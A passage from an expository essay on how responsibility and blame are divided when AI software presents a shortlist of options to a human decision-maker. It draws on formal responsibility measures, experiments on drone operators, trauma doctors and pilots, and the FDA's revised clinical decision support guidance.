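These two numbers describe the housing officer better than the ratio does. She may have added no information of her own and still made the most reasonable choice among the four files. In an inquiry, that would weaken both the claim that she was an independent check and the case for disciplining her.

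The second number is hard to obtain. It depends on the units of benefit, so doubling every benefit in the example, to 6 and 4, lowers it from 0.37 to 0.14 even though the choice is the same. More importantly, someone has to decide how much each household would benefit from the flat. If people disagree about whether illness or waiting time matters more, that dispute would have to be settled first. "Best" also means only the best of the options the officer had, so she can score a perfect 1 by picking well from four files that should never have been the final four.

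### Panels, clerks and the last word

Many allocations involve more than one person. Suppose a panel of eleven replaces the officer and votes to give the flat to household B. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a member's degree of responsibility for the result as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result hinged on that member's vote. If the panel votes 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the matter, so $k = 5$ and each member has a degree of 1/6. If it votes 6 to 5, every member of the majority is already decisive, so $k = 0$ and each has a degree of 1. Someone whose act was no cause of the result has a degree of 0.

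These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the 6 to 5 vote, six people each have the full degree of 1, and nobody's responsibility reduces anybody else's. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the definition matches, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility. But it has an awkward consequence for institutions, because a panel member who privately doubts a decision but votes with the majority lowers the degree of everyone else who voted for it.

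The vote comes out quite differently under the stricter test that Jiang and Naumov applied to the clemency case. In their formal model, a number of agents each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. A formula $\gamma$ is true of acceptable results and false of unacceptable ones. Writing $R$ for the set of agents who could have made $\gamma$ true whatever the others did,

$$\text{gap: } \gamma \text{ false and } |R| = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{diffusion: } \gamma \text{ false and } |R| \ge 2$$

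If all eleven members vote at once and choose wrongly, there is a responsibility gap even at 6 to 5, because no single vote could have guaranteed a better result regardless of how the other ten voted. Under the two definitions, every member of the majority has either full responsibility or none.

The order in which people act can affect who is responsible. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest whose rules require a woman and a man in the same colour. If they dress without consulting one another and nobody matches, there is a responsibility gap, because none of them could have guaranteed a match alone. If Ann dresses first and neither man matches her, responsibility is diffused between Bob and Charles, because either could have done so. If Ann dresses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. Having someone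 who can always repair the result act last removes the gap, but responsibility is still diffused if someone who acted earlier could also have guaranteed a good result.

The housing officer makes the final choice but often can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the family of five whom a clerk recorded as a family of two had the strongest claim to the flat. A correct entry would not have guaranteed them the flat, because the officer might have picked someone else, and the officer could not have picked them because they were not on her list. This is a responsibility gap by Jiang and Naumov's test, with the same structure as the clemency case. The officer's degree of responsibility is 1/2 by Chockler and Halpern's definition, because one change, correcting the entry, would have made her choice decisive. This assumes a simple model in which the correction would have put the family on her list.

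An office could close the formal gap by letting the officer open all 200 files. She alone would then be responsible, because she could have housed the family whatever the clerk typed. But she would have had no reason to open that file, and the entry inside it would have been wrong. Permission to look at everything can therefore make someone responsible on paper who has no practical way to exercise that responsibility. Formal gaps may also be hard to find in a large organisation, since Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient procedure can check every process of this kind for gaps or for diffusion.

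Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average of her degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

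Suppose the officer believed there was one chance in 50 that a typing error had kept a stronger applicant off her list. Her degree of blame for such an exclusion is one-fiftieth of 1/2, or 1%. If she knew that the clerks garbled the best application one time in four, it would be 12.5%. On this definition, an overseer who never learns the error rate is less to blame than one who does, which gives her a reason not to ask. Chockler and Halpern note that what a person *should* have known may matter more in legal arguments. Judging the overseer by that standard removes her reason not to ask.

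They also say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person could have taken, though moral judgement seems to need both. Neither definition would distinguish an officer who picked household B because its need was greatest from one who picked it because the applicant was her cousin.

### What the person feels

An overseer who feels responsible will probably take more care, so it matters whether choosing from a short list weakens that feeling. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its data come from the same experiment that *Give Me a Choice* used to study autonomy and speed, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

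The researchers recruited 280 people online and kept 274 for the analysis. Each participant oversaw a self-flying delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, all six were available, or only four, two or one, with the rest greyed out as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

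In the first nine flights, the simulated AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Participants without a real choice also gave lower ratings of having caused the crash and of having understood or foreseen it.

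By the entropy measure, if all six actions would otherwise be equally likely, a participant could have at most 100% control with six actions to choose from, 77% with four, 39% with two and zero with one (ignoring the button that rejected everything). This maximum falls each time the list shrinks, but the feeling of responsibility didn't fall significantly until only one action was left. The researchers had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a smaller decline between six actions and two. But any such decline was small compared with the drop at one.

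An employer could welcome this, since two options may be enough to keep staff feeling responsible, but it also invites abuse. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, options that exist only to give the person something to choose between. The reject button was arguably one of these, because rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

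The last flight also casts doubt on whether people's feeling of responsibility reflected their actual control. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash, yet people with two, four or six available actions accepted more responsibility for it than people with one, presumably because they could imagine that another button would have worked. A housing officer might likewise blame herself for choosing the wrong file of four when all four were poor choices.

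The experiment did not test how people feel when a list hides the right answer. Before the last flight, the AI never removed the right answer, and in the last flight there wasn't one. No participant was in the position of the officer who learns that a better-qualified family was missing from her screen. She might well feel deceived, or responsible for less. Participants also rated their responsibility using a single statement, which they could have read as being about causing the crash, deserving blame, or both.

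The paper is inconsistent about the responsibility of the other parties. According to the abstract, participants' views of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between conditions. The results section reports the same for the developer but a significant effect for the AI, with a difference between the groups with one and six actions. Its only description of the one-action ratings is that they "varied more", so the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper is therefore weak evidence on whether any responsibility the overseer loses moves to the system.

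*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two earlier laboratory experiments in which participants' sense of responsibility more closely matched how much control they had. Participants sorted items as defective or intact, helped by a program that also classified each item. Some had an easy version of the task and others a hard one, and everyone in the main experiment used both a good program and a poor one. Those with the hard version rated their responsibility at 4.3 on average with the poor program and 2.5 with the good one. The entropy model predicted responsibility shares of 69% and 12%, respectively.

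People's ratings of their own responsibility followed their measured contribution fairly well, and they rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves. However, the conditions affected how responsible people felt most strongly through how good they thought the program was, more than through how much they had actually contributed. A feeling of responsibility that matches a person's influence can also accompany poor decisions. Participants with the hard task overestimated themselves and departed from the good program more than they should have, so their measured contribution was well above the ideal.

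Part of the difference may be that these participants received a verdict, while those in the drone study chose from a set of options. Someone who sees that a program performs better than she does has a reason to feel that the program mostly determined the result, but someone given two options still has to choose between them.

### Why an AI partner can increase the feeling

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member was an AI system than when it was another human, although one might expect the opposite. They ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans, in which the second member was either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found the team at fault,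 for instance for discriminatory lending, but did not show which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the human being judged.

| Study | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discrimination) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (serious harm) | Another employee's | about 65 | 51.4 |
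| 2 (minor filing error) | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (irresponsible loans) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (discrimination) | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 (discrimination) | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of the responsibility was higher with an AI partner every time, but it was not always more than half. In the first study, participants with an AI partner put slightly more than half on the AI, but less than others put on a colleague.

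Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People consider an AI less free than a colleague because it works within instructions and limits that humans set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second study, this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers also tested whether people took responsibility because an AI threatened their sense of worth, or because they thought it lacked a mind, and found no support for either explanation.

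This need not conflict with the drone study, where working with a restrictive AI made people feel *less* responsible, because the two studies made different comparisons. Faas and colleagues varied how many options the same AI left open. Nyilasy and colleagues varied whether the partner was an AI or a person, and their stories gave the human no list to choose from. Both results fit the idea that people attribute responsibility to whoever seems free to have done otherwise. A participant with only one button doesn't seem free, and neither does an AI working alongside a human colleague.

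Differences in method could also explain some of it. Drone participants pressed buttons and watched a crash, whereas loan participants imagined a mistake. The slider made participants divide responsibility between the AI and the human, so any they took off one went to the other, while drone participants rated each party separately. The loan studies were also not preregistered, which leaves more room for chance findings, though the same pattern in four samples makes a fluke less likely.

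If perceived freedom is the right explanation, an officer who receives four files from a program may feel more responsible than one who receives the same four from a colleague, because the colleague could obviously have chosen differently. That would be odd, since both officers have the same control. Neither set of studies tested this prediction.

### Whom other people blame

The officer may have little say in how much responsibility others assign to her. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra had some participants make a decision that could be selfish or generous, after reading advice from a human, advice from an AI, or no advice. The researchers measured blame by showing evaluators what each person had done and letting them give up some of their own money to reduce that person's money.

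Evaluators hardly punished generous behaviour. They punished selfish behaviour less if the person had received selfish advice than if she had received none, and more if she had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a human or an AI, although the researchers had predicted a difference. Evaluators did rate selfish people as more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human. That agrees with the loan studies, but it also means that evaluators can rate someone as more responsible without punishing her more.

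Option-presenting systems give no advice, so an officer who picks badly from an unranked list can't say that the software told her to. She may therefore not get the lighter punishment that people give after selfish advice, even if the list influenced her just as much as advice would have.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 people on blame in a hospital. In the scenario, an AI system that sorts incoming patients by urgency wrongly gives one a low priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. Depending on the version, the system needed the nurse's authorisation, she could intervene when necessary, or she had no part once it was running.

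People blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to authorise decisions or could only step in, and far less if she had no part in them. The public apparently does not share lawyers' and regulators' emphasis on the difference between authorising and stepping in. This is consistent with Douer and Meyer's weapon model, in which the two arrangements can give the human the same share of control.

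The second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and limits. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse significantly less. If the same holds in housing, proof that the filter was defective would increase the blame on the developer and the manager without significantly reducing the blame on the officer.

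Participants may have been right about the nurse, since someone who must authorise each decision may have had a chance to notice that the patient was seriously ill. Experiments with money give a clearer case because the researcher can ensure that the person in the middle has no good option.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher ran experiments in which one participant, called the dictator, controls how a sum of money is divided, and others can then pay to punish. Dictators could delegate the choice between a fair and an unfair division. Delegating was an effective way to shift punishment away from themselves, and this was a strong motive to delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formal measure of responsibility, which predicted punishment better than measures based on the result or on intentions alone.

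That result is easy to defend, since the delegate could have chosen the fair division. In Oexl and Grossman's (2013) *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair divisions once the dictator delegated. Dictators who acted selfishly through an intermediary still received less punishment than those who did so directly, and they earned more. The intermediary received more punishment for choosing between the two unfair divisions, despite having no power to make the result fair.

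Picking from a system's list is uncomfortably close to picking from a restricted set, where someone earlier in the process removes the acceptable options and the person who picks from what is left attracts the blame. This arrangement can protect a manager even if he didn't intend it to. It also gives an institution a reason to keep a human picking from the list even when she adds nothing to the decision.

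The analogy has limits. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that such experiments measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through blame for unequal divisions of money. Keeping most of a windfall in a laboratory differs from refusing a family a home. The dictators also chose to delegate in front of the people who could punish them, whereas applicants for housing rarely know who set the length of a list. If anything, that should make it easier to escape blame in an office than in a laboratory, but these results can't establish that.

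### Feeling too little and being blamed for too much

The "moral buffer" that Cummings describes makes people feel less responsible than they are because an interface stands between them and their actions. She distinguishes it from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people suspend their own moral standards to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer requires no such motive, but the interface makes it less clear who is acting, and disengagement may follow.

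Remoteness is central to her account. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. When they could see the person, 70% refused, compared with 35% when they could not. A housing officer reads about the four households on her list, but the other 196 are more remote than Milgram's hidden victim because nothing reminds her that they exist.

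*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator who had limited control can wrongly be held morally and legally responsible when an automated system fails. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the system instead of the operator. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them.

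With a moral buffer, a person feels responsible for less than she controls, while in a moral crumple zone, other people hold her responsible for more than she controlled. Identifying either one requires knowing how much control she had. If a drone operator has only one button and feels little responsibility, that is not a moral buffer, because her feeling is roughly correct.

For systems that only present options, the evidence for a moral buffer is weak. Participants who had two or more actions to choose from still felt responsible, and people with an AI partner took more responsibility than those with a human colleague. Milgram's participants were obeying a person in authority, so his results apply to software only by analogy. The evidence for the crumple zone is stronger, particularly the punishment of intermediaries who had no fair option. But none of these experiments studied people over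 a year of work in a housing office, where routine might weaken the sense of responsibility that participants kept through ten short videos.

An officer can face both errors in the same case. She takes too little responsibility if she dismisses her choice of household B over the other three because "the system gave me the names", and she is given too much if newspapers blame her for the exclusion of the family of five. (Whether she could agree in advance to answer for that exclusion is a question about consent.) If a complaint is only about who chose the tenant, it will not separate the two outcomes, and she will be named for both.

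## What changes when the recommendation is left out?

When the housing officer picks one of her four files, she can't defend a bad choice by saying that the software advised it. Several researchers think decision software should leave out the recommendation more often. They are mainly concerned with how well people think, and they argue that people who are given an answer tend to either accept it without much thought or ignore it.

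### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for leaving out the recommendation by comparing two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never offers an answer. Only three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Bluster, though the audience was hardly a neutral sample.

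Most decision software recommends an option and then explains why. Miller objects that these explanations only defend the recommendation. If a doctor asks why the program chose diagnosis A instead of B, she gets the reasons against B but none in its favour, so she can't judge whether B might be right.

Under Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to examine, though the software may first filter out unlikely ones. The person reads the evidence for and against one option, then either decides or moves on to another. His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, of which the program highlights three. If the doctor examines basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it.

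Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an unranked list is not enough, because it encourages an open mind without helping anyone test an idea.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI on a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. In its usual form, the weight that a finding $e$ gives to a hypothesis $h$ is

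$$\text{woe}(h:e) = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 10% of other lesions do. Bleeding then has a weight of +2. If 10% of carcinomas itch, compared with 20% of other lesions, itching has a weight of −1. When findings are independent given the diagnosis, their weights add up, so a lesion that both bleeds and itches has a total of +1, which means the odds of carcinoma have doubled. Carcinoma may still be unlikely. If the odds were 1 to 9 beforehand, they are now 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

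In experiments, Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less with this evidence than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. People given the evidence were also slightly more likely than those given recommendations to disregard the system when it would have helped (under-reliance).

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. He recommends the approach for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore. A housing officer's decisions have high stakes, but an officer with a backlog may not have the time.

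### Help before the conclusion

Process-oriented support is a broader idea, in which software helps with the hard parts of reaching a decision, such as collecting scattered facts, instead of producing the decision for someone to check. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) calls these tools "pre-conclusive" because people use them while reasoning and draw the final conclusion themselves.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. Each pilot had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, and the researchers compared four versions of the table. The first had no AI support. The second marked up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. With three marks, this is closer to a ranked shortlist than to a single recommendation.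 The third recommended nothing but used yellow and red to flag possible problems at each airport, both in normal flight and in the emergency. The fourth combined the flags with the recommendations.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system's top choice was Hanover. Hanover looked sensible, except that many other planes bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the program took no account of traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They then counted how many chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

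| Version of the tablet | Overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Flags | 4 of 8 |
| Flags and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group with the plain table. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, later describe the flags as leading to less overreliance than recommendations, but groups of eight are too small to show this. If the two versions were equally risky, a gap of at least 6 to 4 in that direction would appear by chance about three times in ten.

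The plain table led to the fewest oversights, but after an engine failure, pilots who had only the table took 99 seconds longer to decide than those with flags. In that scenario, pilots with recommendations were not significantly faster than those with flags. Pilots may save time when software gathers the facts, then lose some of it checking a recommendation they had no part in forming.

Zhang and Reicherts also describe an experiment in which people chose funds to suit a given investor. One program recommended funds, while the other asked people to explain their own plan and then added feedback to it. People who received feedback had slightly more diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They also seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions, whereas people who received recommendations tended to blame the AI when they were dissatisfied with the result. Still, participants were evenly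 split on which program they preferred, and found that the recommendations gave them more new ideas.

An even more limited assistant may be useful. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 54 people, in which participants chose between two options after uncovering facts about them one at a time. They could take notes and ask a chatbot to summarise them. The chatbot was instructed to restate the notes impartially, and after each summary it asked what the person still needed to know. Across the two experiments, participants chose more accurately and felt more confident with this help than without it. The assistant could still influence a choice through what it emphasised in a summary, but it worked only from facts the person had chosen to record.

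### Informing and recommending in the trauma room

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think that leaving out the recommendation has greater drawbacks than these results might suggest. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, they studied the treatment of badly injured children, where doctors have to act within minutes on incomplete information.

Thirty-five medical providers, nearly all of them doctors, completed an online experiment with 12 simulated cases based on real patients. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. For each patient, the participants had to decide, among other things, whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether the patient needed brain surgery. They had about two minutes per case, which was the length of a spoken report (about 90 seconds) plus 30 seconds. The researchers excluded one participant's decisions because of technical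 problems, which left 34 people and 816 decisions.

In three cases the participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, a similar display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments when the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of the 12 recommendations planned for each participant were right.

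| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information against no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a 50% chance of being right to 64%, and one of 1.26 would raise it to 56%. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect, so only the combination of information and recommendation did significantly better than no support.

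The last row compares recommendation directly with information alone, and the difference is not significant. The interval runs from a slight disadvantage for recommendation to more than double the odds, so the study doesn't show that recommendation works better than information alone or that the two work equally well.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations. The display included a risk estimate, which might have helped by itself. In 134 of the 408 decisions in this condition, the participant had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Participants corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15 decisions. In another 29, they saw a correct recommendation before giving their first answer, which was correct. If participants were following the recommendations, one would expect them to do worse when the recommendation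 was wrong, but Mastrianni and colleagues did not find this.

More troubling, the groups' accuracy differed even on answers chosen before either group had seen a recommendation for the case. Among final answers that participants chose while the report was still running, 64% were correct in the condition with recommendations and 55% with information alone. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the 64% figure excludes wrong answers that people later corrected, but there were too few corrections to explain all of it. Chance may account for the rest.

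Eighteen participants took the recommendations into account, and several of them said that a conflicting one made them reconsider, which suggests one way a recommendation can help. An emergency doctor thought this was useful even when the AI was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that information alone may not challenge people in the same way, since under time pressure they tend to look for facts that support their first idea. Twelve other participants ignored the recommendations, partly because they thought them insensitive to the details of a case.

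Participants also feared that if they rejected a recommendation, colleagues might lose trust in them or they might face legal trouble. Doctors the researchers interviewed while designing the display were especially concerned about recommendations that would stay in a patient's electronic record. One surgical resident admitted that in a real emergency, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Mastrianni and colleagues point out that a recommendation can take some authority from the doctor while leaving her with all the responsibility.

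A recommendation that improves one decision may still leave the person no better prepared for the next. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina studied people recruited online who made decisions about nutrition. In the third experiment, participants saw an explanation from the AI but no recommendation, and had to work out the answer themselves. They made more accurate decisions and learned from the task. According to Mastrianni and colleagues' summary, people who received a recommendation after making their own decision learned nothing measurable.

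Gajos and Mamykina hypothesize that people engage more deeply with an explanation when they need it to reach an answer. This seems reasonable, but what people learn depends on what the explanation contains. Facts about nutrition still apply to the next decision, whereas a housing officer who studied why the software favoured certain files would mostly learn the software's criteria. That could help her notice a bad filter, or just teach her to choose as the filter does.

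### Hints that work like recommendations

Software can make an answer obvious without explicitly recommending it. In *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger use information-systems researcher Mark Silver's distinction between suggestive guidance, which makes a recommendation, and informative guidance, which provides relevant facts without implying what to do. Quasi-suggestive guidance falls between the two. It makes no explicit recommendation, but the user can directly infer one.

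A bare score often belongs in the middle category. If the officer's four files had scores of 91, 64, 60 and 58, she could see which household the software favoured without an explicit recommendation. Displaying totals for the weight of evidence side by side could have the same effect.

Schemmer and colleagues propose that software should explain its reasoning but withhold its conclusion. One of their examples illustrates how difficult this is. A bank's program shows a loan officer that the applicant earns £30,000 and that the AI's decision would change if the income were £45,000. Since a higher income rarely counts against a borrower, the officer can infer that the AI would refuse the loan.

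A review of earlier experiments includes one by Lai and colleagues on spotting deceptive texts. The program never displayed its verdict, but it highlighted the words that had influenced it and used colour to show in which direction. People were right 70.7% of the time with the coloured words and 60.4% without help. This improvement isn't good evidence for withholding recommendations, because a reader could infer the verdict from whichever colour dominated. The evidence in the review is also thin. Only five of the 256 articles found in the search met the criteria for inclusion, and none of the five measured whether people engaged more with the task.

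People can also anchor on numbers, staying too close to the first figure they see. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people received an AI's risk prediction at the start of a task. They were better at moving away from incorrect predictions when they had more time. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite a study in which some intensive care and emergency doctors preferred a summary of the patient's information to a risk score because they thought a score could challenge their authority.

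Colour alone seems to have influenced the pilots. When Hamburg closed, some tablets flagged Berlin in red because its runway was slightly wet. Pilots with the plain table said briefly that the runway was no problem, or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red flag found it hard to ignore, even though they also considered the runway safe. One pilot whose tablet made no recommendations said he looked at Hanover because of the red flag. The designers had meant the flag only as information, but it pushed pilots towards the airport that the other version recommended.

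### Cover, challenge and the same four files

A recommendation can change an overseer's incentives even if it teaches her nothing, because she can cite it in her defence. A simple model shows how. Suppose the software recommends one of two households, and the officer believes that the recommendation is wrong with probability $q$. If she follows a wrong recommendation she receives blame $b_f$, and if she overrides a right one she receives $b_o$. An officer who wants to minimise her expected blame will override only when $q\,b_f > (1-q)\,b_o$, which means

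$$q > \frac{b_o}{b_o + b_f}$$

An officer deciding which of two households gets a flat can make a mistake by following a wrong recommendation or by overriding a right one. If both mistakes attract equal blame, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override attracts three times as much blame, she overrides only if she is more than 75% sure the recommendation is wrong. If she is 70% sure that the other household should get the flat, she still follows the recommendation.

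Blame does seem to be unequal in this way. In Leib and colleagues' experiments, bad advice reduced punishment and ignoring good advice increased it. The doctors' fears about rejecting a recommendation fit the same pattern, but they don't show that a court would treat the doctors more harshly.

When the software recommends nothing, the overseer can't cite a recommendation in her defence, and she doesn't have to justify departing from one. This removes a reason to act against her own judgement. It also leaves her more exposed to blame, which is fair only to the extent that she controlled the outcome. She has no single answer to anchor on, but she also has nothing to contradict a hasty first impression. The lack of a contradicting view probably matters more in a trauma room, where doctors often decide before they have heard all the facts, than in an office where someone can reread the files.

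A system that leaves out the recommendation still filters the options. Miller's program still narrows seven diagnoses to three, and evidence about those three does not help a doctor whose patient has one of the other four, unless she thinks to look beyond the highlighted ones. The housing officer would likewise see better evidence about the same four households.

Evaluative AI also has a particular difficulty with allocation. Doctors can find out whether itching counts against a diagnosis, but whether an irregular income should count against a household is a question of policy. Miller accepts that his framework doesn't help to determine what the people affected value. A display that lists irregular income under "against" therefore already reflects one side of a dispute about who should get housing. The officer may not notice this, because people tend to trust information more readily than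 advice. One participant in the trauma study expected the summary of a patient's findings to be "pretty objective", and Mastrianni and colleagues warn that people may check such summaries less critically than recommendations.

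## When does the law treat presenting options as making the decision?

The housing office's software recommends no one and an officer makes every choice, but whether this exempts the office from regulation depends on the law in question. American, European and British lawmakers have set different tests for when software that supports a decision has in effect made it. These tests determine which duties fall on the people who build or use the software, but not who deserves blame for a particular allocation.

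### American medical software: a list or a single answer

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which can mean that the maker needs the agency's clearance before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

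1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

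The third criterion matters most for systems that present options. The FDA's term "recommendations" covers lists of treatment options, whether or not they are in order of priority, as well as outputs that name one choice. A list counts as long as the developer does not intend the software to replace or direct the professional's judgement. A program that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a patient would therefore meet this criterion.

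Under its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA regulated a program as a device if it gave the doctor "a single, specific, selected output". According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency applied the same rule to software that calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease.

The FDA seems to have had two reasons for this rule. One was the statute's wording. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the agency put significant weight on the plural "recommendations". The other was automation bias, which the agency discussed in 2022 under the third criterion. A doctor shown one answer may simply accept it, whereas a list at least gives her options to compare.

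But people can also over-rely on a list. In Zhang and colleagues' flight simulator study, the pilots who most often overlooked the traffic at Hanover had a display that could recommend up to three airports. A medical program with the same format would have counted as offering a list.

The rule also attracted the opposite complaint, that it made software worse. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that critics, including companies and policymakers, argued that developers had to "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines pointed to one treatment. Senator Bill Cassidy accused the agency of adding limits not in the statute. Danzis and Dworkin are lawyers at Covington, and Danzis chairs its medical device group, so they are close to the industry's side of the dispute.

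Still, the objection seems right. If the guidelines clearly favoured one antibiotic for a patient, a developer could have met the third criterion by adding a second drug that no competent doctor would choose. The doctor would have no more real choice than before and might pick the worse drug by mistake. Faas and colleagues warned designers against such pseudo-choices, and the 2022 rule gave developers a legal motive to create them.

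The FDA changed its approach on 6 January 2026, and reissued the guidance on 29 January. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means that it will not enforce the requirements for devices. Its examples include these pairs:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates |
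|---|---|
| Recommends a specific approved antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury |

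The programs in each pair differ in the data they use or in how urgent the decision is, not in how many options they offer. Urgency matters under the fourth criterion because the FDA thinks a professional with a time-critical task is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The trauma-room display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested would therefore probably fail the criterion, even in the version that gave only information.

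Asking whether the doctor could check an answer addresses automation bias better than counting how many answers the software gives. But that test still concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, so software can pass it even if most doctors never look at the basis for its recommendations.

The change also gives developers less legal security than it might seem to. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that software with a single output still fails the third criterion, and the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it. A later administration could reverse that choice without any change to the statute. Danzis and Dworkin add that the agency has not defined how a developer should determine that only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger, who also advise device companies, generally think the FDA has been too strict with low-risk software. But they question whether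 it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a badly validated risk score could harm patients.

### What counts as preparation under the EU's AI Act

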